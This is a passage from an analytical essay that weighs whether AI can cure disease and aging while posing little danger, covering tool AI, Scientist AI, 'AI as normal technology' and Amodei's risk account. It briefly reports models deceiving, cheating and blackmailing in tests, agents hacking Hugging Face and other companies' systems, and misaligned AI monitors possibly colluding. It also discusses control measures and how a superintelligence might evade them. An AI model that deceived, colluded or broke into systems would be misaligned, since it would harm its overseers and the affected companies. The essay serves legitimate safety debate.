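The arguments for the linking premise mostly concern an AI that has broad knowledge and can act on it. Some people accept those arguments and still expect AI to transform medicine, because they think the cures don't require such an AI. Some of them favor specialized models. Others would build an AI with broad knowledge but no goals of its own, which would answer scientists' questions and leave any action to them. If either group is right, K refers to a much less frightening machine than a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

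### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that the order of the amino acids fully determines the shape. But a typical chain could fold in so many ways that no computer could try them all. AlphaFold avoids that search by learning from proteins whose shapes biologists have already measured.

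A user enters a sequence of amino acids, and AlphaFold searches databases of known proteins for similar sequences and lines them up, according to Mind Matters (2025). Related proteins in different species usually keep roughly the same shape even as their sequences drift apart, so comparing them gives clues to that shape. For instance, if two distant positions on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the chain folds. AlphaFold's neural network combines these clues with physical constraints, such as that two atoms cannot occupy the same space, and outputs a three-dimensional structure.

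AlphaFold's training data came from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited structures since 1971. Every two years since 1994, researchers have also run a contest in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins before they can see the measured structures. *Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* says the data bank and the contest made AlphaFold's success possible. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2 exceeded the score that researchers had set for accuracy comparable to an experiment, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog by North Carolina academics. AlphaFold2 could not have memorized the answers, because they were still secret.

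This design gives AlphaFold no aim in the world. It was trained only to place atoms close to where biologists had measured them. It doesn't choose among actions or follow up on its last answer. More computers would make it faster, but no part of the program tries to get them. Instrumental convergence doesn't apply to AlphaFold because it is a thesis about plans, and AlphaFold doesn't make any. AlphaFold also doesn't give the reasoning behind the shapes it predicts, but its safety doesn't depend on anyone understanding it, because biologists can check a shape in a laboratory and a wrong one harms nobody by itself.

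### Javorsky's case for purpose-built models

*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) argues that AI already helps patients where experts apply it to well-defined problems, and that investors should fund that work instead of superintelligence. Javorsky said on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that AI reads mammograms well because it can learn from many high-quality images that radiologists have already sorted into cancer and not cancer. It can predict whether a new compound will be toxic because researchers have large libraries of older compounds and know which ones harmed people. AI can also design new drug molecules, which she considers closer to chemistry than to biology. She credits this kind of work to small startups and universities, although AlphaFold, another specialized tool, came from Google DeepMind.

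All these tasks suit machine learning. According to the biotech publication Timmerman Report, AI tends to do especially well when it has enough relevant observations, an objective precise enough to optimize, and feedback that is fast, inexpensive and trustworthy. Protein folding met these conditions unusually well. Javorsky credits AlphaFold's success to data as much as to AI, and she wants more datasets like UK Biobank, a British project that has followed 500,000 people for some 20 years. She said recent headlines about predicting Alzheimer's ten years earlier came from ordinary machine learning on those records.

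A tool that only reads images could save many lives. About 99% or more of breast cancer patients survive for five years if doctors find the cancer while it is still localized, compared with about 33% once it has spread, according to figures in The Argument. The gap overstates what a better scanner would achieve, because survival is counted from diagnosis, so finding tumors earlier can raise the five-year rate even if patients die on the same day they would have otherwise. But part of the gap reflects a real benefit of early detection, and a model that sorts mammograms has no way to cause a catastrophe.

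Javorsky also doubts on theoretical grounds that superintelligence would do much better, because biology has no short list of basic laws from which a computer could work everything out. Simulating one human body for a week, Javorsky writes, would take the age of the universe even with graphics chips covering the Earth. She concludes that people can only measure biological truth, not compute it. That conclusion goes too far. AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold by using patterns in data instead of simulating the physics, and a more capable AI might find other shortcuts. Her point about measurement still holds, though, because AlphaFold needed decades of measurements to learn from.

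Specialized models can also fail badly. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) describes one that predicted what enzymes do. Its makers applied it to 450 enzymes of unknown function and checked three in the laboratory. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, who had studied one of the enzymes for over a decade, saw that the prediction for it was wrong because she had already disproved it. She found hundreds of other errors. UniProt, a public database, already listed 135 of the supposedly new results, and the model had assigned the same narrow function to 12 different enzymes. Such mistakes waste time but don't endanger humanity. They do suggest that even a large collection of specialized models would need a great deal of expert labor to deliver cures.

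Javorsky hopes for less than Amodei does. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she objects to the word "cure" and hopes for personalized treatments that would turn cancer into a manageable chronic condition. An optimist who relies on her argument for safety therefore can't assume that the tools she favors would also end most disease, let alone aging.

### Tools in place of superintelligence

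The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark help lead the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works, and they apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay last revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He doesn't object in the same way to systems that lack at least one of these properties. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive, and AlphaFold is superb at one task but neither general nor autonomous. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre expects managing them to take major effort. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he writes that a tool can still hurt people, but he compares it to a chainsaw and the alternative to a pet tiger.

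Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, defines "tool AI" as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He points out that tool AI had just won a Nobel Prize (for AlphaFold), and thinks it can deliver almost everything people now hope to get from AI. A system that escaped human control would not be a tool by his definition, so the safety half of his view is easy to defend. The dispute is then over whether systems that meet the definition could find the cures.

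Tegmark and Aguirre would both make developers prove that a system qualifies. Tegmark notes that regulators hold jet engines to less than one failure per million hours and nuclear reactors to less than one meltdown in a million years of operation. He wants companies to supply similar numbers before they can release any AI with human-level abilities across the board. Aguirre asks for a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He suggests that the reason could come from a mathematical proof, such as a proof that people can always shut the program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre calls extending this to AI very ambitious, though he expects AI that writes proofs to help.

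Aguirre writes of his proposal, "Yes, it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases." He thinks the delay is worth it because people can build the more powerful AI later, once they know how to do so safely, but might not recover from building it too early. Tegmark would accept waiting another couple of decades. The cures would still come, but without the speed that makes Amodei's forecast so attractive, and many people who are now old or ill would die during the wait.

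### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, has proposed a system that would keep the broad knowledge and drop the goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. One component, a world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. Another, an inference machine, uses the theories to answer questions. Neither has to commit itself to a single theory. Each theory gets a probability that depends on the evidence, and the answer is an average over all the theories, with the likelier ones counting for more:

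P(answer given data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory given data) × P(answer given theory)

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a drug makes mice live longer and researchers ask whether it would do the same for people. One theory, with a probability of 50%, is that the drug slows a process that mice and people share, which would give it a 60% chance of working in people. A second theory, at 30%, is that it only prevents a cancer common in laboratory mice, which would give it a 5% chance. A third, at 20%, is that the mice live longer because the drug reduces their appetite and they eat less, which would give it a 10% chance. Weighting each chance by the probability of its theory gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.335, or about 34%, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would answer 60%.

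The same probabilities can be used to choose the next experiment. If researchers give untreated mice as little food as the treated ones eat, the appetite theory predicts that both groups will live equally long, and the other two predict that they won't, so the experiment is informative. Identifying it doesn't require an AI that wants to extend life. Bengio and colleagues argue that this kind of calculation could replace goal-seeking agents in scientific discovery.

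Bengio and colleagues would keep goals out of Scientist AI by changing what it learns from. Developers train agents by rewarding them for reaching goals, and today's language models learn to imitate people and then to please them. Scientist AI would learn only to explain its data and attach accurate probabilities, and its training objective wouldn't depend on its actions in the world. It would have to model people, who have goals, but Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can model agents without being one. Users could also ask it to justify each step of an explanation, which they can't do with AlphaFold.

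Scientist AI would also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the agent could proceed only if the estimate was below a limit that people had set. Bengio and colleagues include this use because companies may build powerful agents anyway.

The 2025 paper is a research plan for a system that did not yet exist, and in June of that year Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues recognize that agency might emerge in such a network without anyone intending it, and part of their plan is meant to prevent this. Their claim that the system is "safe by design" therefore depends on how well the approximation works, which only experiments on large systems can establish. Yudkowsky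 had already told Ngo that he doubted anyone could separate deep scientific ability from the ability to plan, which the proposal must do to succeed.

### Whether specialists could solve aging

*I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* praises AlphaFold but concedes that it has not yet revolutionized drug development. AlphaFold predicts a protein's static shape, but proteins move, and many change shape when a drug attaches to them. A researcher who knows the shape still doesn't know whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Aging makes this harder because it affects every organ at once. Someone has to work out which of the many differences between an old body and a young one cause the decline, and the evidence is scattered across genetics, immunology, metabolism and other fields.

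Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, complains that specialized scientific models are usually isolated black boxes and calls for a general AI that can reason across all of science. In *F Cancer*, Marcus, a critic of the industry, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks that cures will also require AI that reasons better about biology. *Why Aren't There More AlphaFolds?* calls AlphaFold one of only a handful of such models. AlphaFold had decades of clean data and a blind test, and if few other biological problems have both, the same method will solve few of them.

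In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) wants faster AI largely because he expects it to speed up medicine and make people richer. Someone who shares those hopes could argue that cures need much more than medical research. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. On this view, general-purpose agents would do more for health than any number of specialized systems like AlphaFold, because they could work in all those industries. They would be dangerous for the same reason, and nobody could remove the danger without losing the benefit.

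Aguirre answers that people can do the general thinking. He sees no need for a million digital geniuses when millions of human ones could use better tools. He also proposes composite systems of many limited components working together under human supervision. Such a system could be very general and capable even though no single component was. Javorsky is hopeful about virtual cells, models that would let researchers test an intervention on a computer before trying it on a patient. A good virtual cell would combine some of the knowledge now split among specialized models.

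These hopes are reasonable, but each step toward a system that could solve aging also makes the system less like AlphaFold. A composite system that reasons about the whole body and proposes experiments has much of the knowledge that made Amodei's virtual biologist worrying, so its safety would depend on how it is supervised. The complaint about narrowness mostly doesn't apply to Scientist AI, which is supposed to have theories about everything. But its knowledge could help someone do harm, and only its lack of goals would distinguish it from the machine people fear. Specialized models are therefore safer but justify only a lower P(K), while Scientist AI might keep P(K) high. Nobody has cured aging with any kind of AI, so there is no direct evidence about how general an AI would have to be to do it.

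### Which kind of AI comes first

Even if tools could find the cures, companies might build general-purpose agents sooner. A specialized model needs its own carefully measured data, and biologists took decades to collect such data on protein structures. A language model can start from text that people have already written, and its developer can sell the result to almost everyone. These advantages have attracted investors, who by Javorsky's figures were on course to spend $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026. That is 75 times the 2025 budget of the US National Cancer Institute, although much of the money goes into data centers that also run ordinary chatbots.

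Researchers also build specialized tools out of general ones. Haseltine's *How A New AI Model Exposes A Hidden Weakness In Cancer Cells* describes a team that used an AI based on ChatGPT to design a new, working protein, and a large model from Yale that produced a hypothesis about cancer that laboratory tests supported. These projects support the use of AI as a tool, because scientists chose the question and tested the answer. They give less support to the idea that medicine could do without general-purpose AI. If the best biological tools start out as language models, progress in medicine will depend partly on the companies that are also building agents.

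DeepMind makes both specialized and general-purpose systems. In February 2026, Hassabis and Manyika described Hassabis's career as an effort to build "the ultimate tool to advance science" and gave AlphaFold, a specialized system, as the leading example. The company also develops Gemini, which competes with ChatGPT and Claude.

In Keep The Future Human's *Executive summary*, Aguirre writes that nearly everybody wants trustworthy tools but that the industry is not on course to build them. He would have governments limit the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three dangerous properties. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection, which would give companies a reason to build those instead. He considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips.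 People who expect safety from tools also need some reason to think that governments will adopt these measures.

### Answers that people act on

An AI that only answers questions still changes the world whenever someone follows its advice. Suppose a laboratory asks Scientist AI which experiment to run, has robots run it, enters the result and asks again. A short program could ask the questions instead. The laboratory would then have built an agent out of a system with no goals, and the agent's goal would be whatever the program kept asking for. No one would need to retrain the AI or defeat its safeguards. Competition would favor the automated version because it would work faster than one in which a scientist asks the questions.

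Predictions can also influence the events they are about. If an AI that people trust predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded whenever its predictions came true might learn to exploit this. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent it by keeping the training objective separate from real-world effects and by limiting the system to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If this works, it also addresses the worry Ngo raised with Yudkowsky about an AI that devotes 1% of its effort to manipulating the people who will carry out its plan, because an AI with no goals for what happens has no reason to slant its advice.

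An AI that only answers questions honestly could still help someone cause harm. Scientists could ask Scientist AI how likely a treatment is to hurt anyone and reject it if the probability is too high, but a terrorist could ask which version of a virus would kill the most people and skip that check. Aguirre points out that a rich criminal who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly wrong, and that a capable, obedient AI would remove those obstacles. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough to stop such requests as long as developers control access. They would not be enough if developers released powerful systems for anyone to modify, so he wants strong restrictions on publication, like those on the details of nuclear weapons. He thinks people might be able to manage all the risks of powerful tools, but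 he is not sure.

### Safety only from the AI they recommend

Someone can consistently believe that AlphaFold's successors, or a Scientist AI under careful supervision, will eventually end most disease and are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That belief may be too hopeful about biology.

However, the charge's third claim, that *AI* will pose little danger, covers every AI that anyone builds. H therefore includes a catastrophe caused by a general-purpose agent that had nothing to do with medicine. On the earlier figures, such an agent has a 90% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing one if it is able, for a total risk of 9%. Even if the medical tools are perfectly safe, someone who puts P(H) at 1% or less can give at most an 11% chance (0.01 / 0.09) that anyone will build such an agent.

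Bengio and colleagues write that the leading companies are focusing on agents that can plan and act across almost every human task. Bengio, Aguirre and Tegmark all campaign against this course because they think it could end in catastrophe, and they expect safety only if the world takes their advice. An optimist who cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can find cures safely, but also expects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep building general-purpose agents, needs another reason to think those agents will do little harm.

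## The reply that AI will remain an ordinary technology under human control

An optimist can expect companies to keep building general-purpose agents and still argue that people will control those agents, as they control power stations and the internet. Marc Andreessen makes the boldest version of this argument. The charge of inconsistency also fits him more closely than it fits other optimists, because he promises enormous benefits and dismisses the danger almost entirely.

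### A program with no wish to kill

Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, bases his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the idea that intelligence has produced most of what is good in human life. He infers that machines that add to our intelligence will improve nearly everything, from medicine to the arts. Every child would have a patient tutor, and every scientist a tireless collaborator. Fortune (2023) described his vision as "a utopia of shared wealth and super productivity."

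Unlike Amodei, Andreessen sets no date for the end of disease or aging, but his optimism about technology is broad enough to include both. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of how different groups imagine AI, quotes his belief that there is no material problem, natural or man-made, "that cannot be solved with more technology." In beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also quote him calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone," a reference to the substance alchemists expected to prolong life as well as make gold.

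Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026) summarizes Andreessen's argument about the danger of AI. He describes AI as a computer program that takes input, processes it and produces output, and that people own and control. In his view, it is math and code, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He reasons that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them that way, but a program has no such history and so has no wish to kill anyone.

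The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied the same month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He objected that Andreessen can't expect AI to be powerful enough to transform the world and then treat it as a harmless appliance when discussing risk. The fact that AI is made of code doesn't show that it is harmless either. The chess program Stockfish is also math and code, with no evolved instinct to survive, yet it beats people who are trying their best to stop it.

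Andreessen has since added a second argument. In the April 2026 podcast *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (a16z, 2026), he said that utopians and doomers both expect change to come faster than it will in a messy world of eight billion people. In June he told an interviewer that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026, *Beyond P(doom)*). But he has not become more worried. In January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, a 2023 conversation about the essay, and in the description it still called fears of existential catastrophe misplaced.

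Slow change would delay the benefits along with the danger, so it doesn't by itself make the benefits safer. Andreessen also regards regulation as an obstacle to progress, but the best-known advocates of the slow-change view think AI will stay under control partly because of some of the same obstacles.

### How slowly AI spreads

Those advocates are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out their view. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan compared AI's importance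 to that of the Industrial Revolution.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. A new method, such as a language model, is an invention. Somebody then has to turn it into a product, such as a code editor, and people have to adopt the product, learn to use it well and reorganize their work around it. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the largest effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they add that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to step in.

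Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence mainly from high-stakes decisions. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people, such as which defendants will commit another crime, and found that most still depend on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could put each improvement on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, as drug testing does.

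The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the opposite. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, while Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and most did not need a hospital committee's approval first.

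Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix risky uses with routine ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but many used it for chores like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI added slower, more thorough "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

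These numbers are old, but newer ones would not settle the dispute, because the AI Futures Project is more concerned with AI companies, governments and armies than with doctors. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without a medical regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their evidence is therefore stronger for hospitals and other places where cures have to arrive than for the places where the AI Futures Project expects the trouble to start.

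### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an extremely clever AI could take over. They argue that a takeover would depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to power. A brilliant physicist with no money, staff or laboratory can change less of the world than a mediocre mayor. People owe their power mostly to their tools, including AI, so advances in AI can make people more powerful too. If they are right, an AI able to find cures for aging and disease is less likely to also be able to cause a catastrophe.

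They support it by predicting that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a computer can search so many moves that no person can keep up. If they are right about persuasion, an AI would have trouble talking people into giving it power.

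The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think that the best people have reached the limit of ability. The group suggests that a skeptic in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began studying forecasters in the 1980s, later identified amateurs who forecast better than the professionals, and newer methods for combining forecasts have improved on the best individuals. The group also points out that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, though it grants that nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

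Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misreads them. They never said that biology sets the limit, and they expect people with better data and better AI to keep improving. The correction is fair, but their argument depends on people remaining an important part of the team. If an AI working alone does as well as an AI with a person, the person's better tools no longer provide protection. An AI could also acquire power without being exceptionally persuasive if people give it access to bank accounts, laboratories and computer networks because it is useful there. Amodei's virtual biologist has such access from the start, so anyone counting on it to find the cures already assumes that it will have a good deal of power.

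### Control without alignment

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor go further on safety. They think control without alignment is possible, needs no scientific breakthrough, and doesn't even look particularly hard. Alignment would give an AI good dispositions, whereas control keeps its conduct within limits whatever its dispositions are, as safeguards do with an anesthesiologist.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe many ways to control AI that fall between sealing a superintelligence in a box and having a person approve everything it does, which people often discuss as if they were the only choices. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterward, and monitoring software can alert a person when the system starts to behave unexpectedly. Engineers can also follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor argue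 that a system that took orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

They would put many of the defenses outside the AI. An AI that writes emails can't tell whether a polite message about an unpaid invoice is honest or the start of a fraud, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of misuse, so this reply addresses some risks that remain even when an AI is perfectly obedient.

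The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures would help while AI is close to human level, and says they might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or more independent. But it compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which wouldn't be stopped by a password good enough to keep out an ordinary thief. Spy agencies also check whether their own staff are loyal, because a traitor can bypass their security. Unlike an email filter guarding against fraudsters, an AI guarding other AIs might plot with them if it were misaligned too.

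In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor don't answer the comparison with spies, and they decline to respond point by point because they think the two sides are talking past each other. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and the comparison is much weaker if no AI ever becomes that capable. They write that readers can accept their economic argument without their safety argument, or the reverse, but both arguments assume that there will be no superintelligence. So an optimist who expects the cures to come from a country of geniuses in a datacenter can't simply adopt their confidence that AI will stay under human control.

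Narayanan and Kapoor do not put a number on the danger either. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative," meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because they were unsure of its path, and better measurements later resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for giving AI catastrophe a probability, so they would make society more resilient rather than act on anyone's estimate. The AI Futures Project responds that some people in early 2020 also dismissed a COVID pandemic as speculative, and that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if one were safe. Great uncertainty also doesn't justify putting the risk below 1%, as the charge's third claim requires under the earlier reading of "little danger." Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the contradiction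 partly because they never make that claim in numerical form.

### The exception for AI that improves itself

The AI Futures Project's central prediction is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI in turn. When the group wrote its reply, it expected this within two to ten years. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that even this would not produce superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the program, and redesigning it cannot remove them. They admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

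By July 2026 Narayanan had given the exception more prominence. He told the International Conference on Machine Learning that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though it did not worry him much. Commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI does, he wrote that many companies had basically reached the point where AI writes all their code, yet they still needed people. He expects people to keep doing the parts of a job that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

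Narayanan considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. He thinks people could lose control if AI's self-improvement became fully automated, and he suggests that regulators concentrate on it. This exception makes his view more persuasive but also more conditional. Amodei promises cures if things go right, and Narayanan expects AI to remain an ordinary technology unless it starts to improve itself without people. Readers of either still need to know how likely the condition is to hold.

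### Newport's case for useful products

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, is more dismissive of talk of superintelligence. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* appeared in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He calls the hope that models will work out the rest themselves a "rhetorical crutch" that futurists have used since the 1960s.

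Newport still thinks the pursuit does harm, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to worry less about the damage they do. He cites the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer. He compares the test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a highway, hoping one avoids crashing for long enough to win a contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are.

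He wants OpenAI and Anthropic to follow ordinary safety rules and build useful products. He also wants outside intervention, because he considers them too committed to superintelligence to reform themselves. He points out that slowing these companies would not stop AI progress, since the systems behind Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins, and those that beat people at games and drive cars through cities, have little to do with language models.

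Newport does not say which innovations are missing or how long they might take. General-purpose models have recently proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, so it is harder to be confident about what the same methods can't do. A reader of his essay also commented that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to do immense harm, because large swarms of agents could exploit flaws in banking or communications systems faster than people could fix them. Newport's argument is much stronger against the prospect of an AI that outwits all of humanity than against that kind of misuse.

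### What slower benefits buy

This reply is consistent, but it means expecting smaller benefits from AI, as its proponents' forecasts show. Newport hopes for a steady supply of exciting tools but does not promise an end to disease. Narayanan and Kapoor expect profound changes spread over decades and decline to describe what comes after. Neither view requires a machine that could do a century of biology in ten years, so both are consistent with expecting little danger, at least for now.

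But a delay lowers the risk only while it lasts. Suppose someone thinks a cure-finding AI has a 5% chance of existing by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2076, and that it would be 90% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe. For the total risk up to 2036 to be 1% or less, the chance that an AI with this ability does cause a catastrophe can be as high as about 22% (0.01 / 0.045). For the same limit to hold up to 2076, that chance can be no higher than about 1.9% (0.01 / 0.54). Decades of experience might justify the lower figure, and this may be the best reason to prefer slow progress. But until people have that experience, they can only predict that they will learn to control AI.

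Andreessen can't use this defense without giving up much of what he promises. He wants the barriers removed, and a16z says he wants open markets instead of regulation to shape AI's future. If AI will soon solve every material problem, his confidence that it will be safe depends almost entirely on the claim that it has no aims of its own.

### Whether agents have aims

The claim that AI will remain an ordinary technology under human control was easier to believe in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered a question and then waited for another. By late 2026, agents could browse the web and buy things for their users, and companies ran large teams of them with little direction. An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action until the task is finished. If one website is down, the agent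 tries another, whereas an ordinary appliance cannot work around a problem.

Agents have aims in a practical sense, at least for the length of a task, because they keep working toward a result and adapt when something gets in their way. Andreessen may be right that nothing inside an agent feels a desire, but the arguments about loss of control require only this behavior.

Andreessen's best answer would be that the aims an agent pursues belong to its user. In a May 2026 conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he described AI as augmenting human thought more than replacing it. This answer works well when the instructions settle everything important. An agent told to buy a particular book for under $20 has little left to decide, but a thousand agents told to find a treatment for Parkinson's disease must choose nearly all the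 intermediate goals, and the user may never learn what most of them were. Some agents broke into real companies' systems during tests, though their developers did not want them to.

None of this shows that an agent would want to kill anyone. As Thorstad argues, having a goal is a long way from pursuing enough power to disempower humanity. But once Andreessen admits that agents have aims in the practical sense, he has to show that those aims will stay harmless, or that people will be able to correct them, in systems far more capable than today's. He can no longer put the chance of losing control of AI near zero without examining any particular system, as he could if AI could not have aims at all.

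Human ownership doesn't solve the problem of misuse either. Andreessen concedes that AI will help bad people do bad things, but he answers that most of those things are already crimes and that defenders can use AI too. That may be enough for fraud and burglary, but it is less reassuring about a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which prosecution did not deter, or a government that writes its own laws. For someone fairly confident of the cures, the earlier limit of about 2% has to cover misuse as well as loss of control. Andreessen could still argue that the makers of AI will give it good aims and keep it from people who would misuse it, but he would then be relying on their work to make a dangerous machine safe.

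## The reply that AI is dangerous but can be made safe, or is worth the risk

Many people who work on AI safety agree with the critics that an AI able to cure aging could be extremely dangerous. Amodei is one, and he thinks its makers can learn to manage the danger in time. Others say people should build such an AI even if the danger stays large, because almost everyone now alive will otherwise die of something it could have cured.

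### Amodei's account of the danger

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion to his essay on the cures. It asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might hire its citizens, or a dictator who controlled it might use it to dominate everyone else. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or change daily life faster than people could adapt.

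Amodei accepts the capability half of the linking premise almost without argument. He writes that the country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. Its citizens would have no bodies, but they could take control of existing robots and cars, or pay people to do things for them. The risk of losing control therefore depends on whether the AI would choose to take over.

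Amodei rejects two opposite views on that point. One is that a machine trained to do what people ask has no source of dangerous impulses, which is close to Andreessen's comparison with a toaster. Amodei answers that developers grow these systems more than they build them, and that models have already deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests. The other is that training will inevitably make a capable AI seek power. He thinks its defenders mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He says a model absorbs a great many humanlike characters from the text it learns from, and later training mostly selects among them. In his experience, the result is not a model that pursues one goal by any means available. A character has habits and scruples as well as aims, so the model need not work out its methods from its goals alone.

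Amodei still worries about a milder version of the pessimists' argument. Models pick up strange behavior, and some of it will be persistent and destructive. A model trained on hundreds of stories about rebellious robots might come to expect itself to rebel. Another might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players. He compares this to the small fraction of people who do terrible harm although almost everyone is taught not to. The comparison offers limited comfort because it is people's differences that usually let the decent majority restrain the rest. AI companies use similar training methods, and Amodei points out that these could fail in many systems at once.

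Like Nielsen, Amodei fears that AI would give people who want to kill the skill they lack. He adds that skill and motive rarely go together today, because anyone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. He worries most about biology, which is also where he promises the greatest benefits.

He gives no probability in the essay. He writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

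### Four defenses, and a change of mind about speed

Amodei's first defense is to train AI to have a good character. Anthropic writes a long document of values and principles, which it calls a constitution, and trains Claude to follow it. It mostly explains reasons instead of listing forbidden acts, because nobody could anticipate every situation. Amodei's goal for 2026 was a Claude that almost never goes against the spirit of the constitution.

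Anthropic also tries to look inside the model. Researchers can now identify tens of millions of patterns in Claude's network that correspond to ideas people understand, and can strengthen some of them to see how Claude's behavior changes. Amodei wants to inspect models this way because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. He compares it to opening a watch that still keeps time but will break next month. The remaining defenses are monitoring models in use, publishing whatever goes wrong, and passing laws that bind companies less careful than Anthropic.

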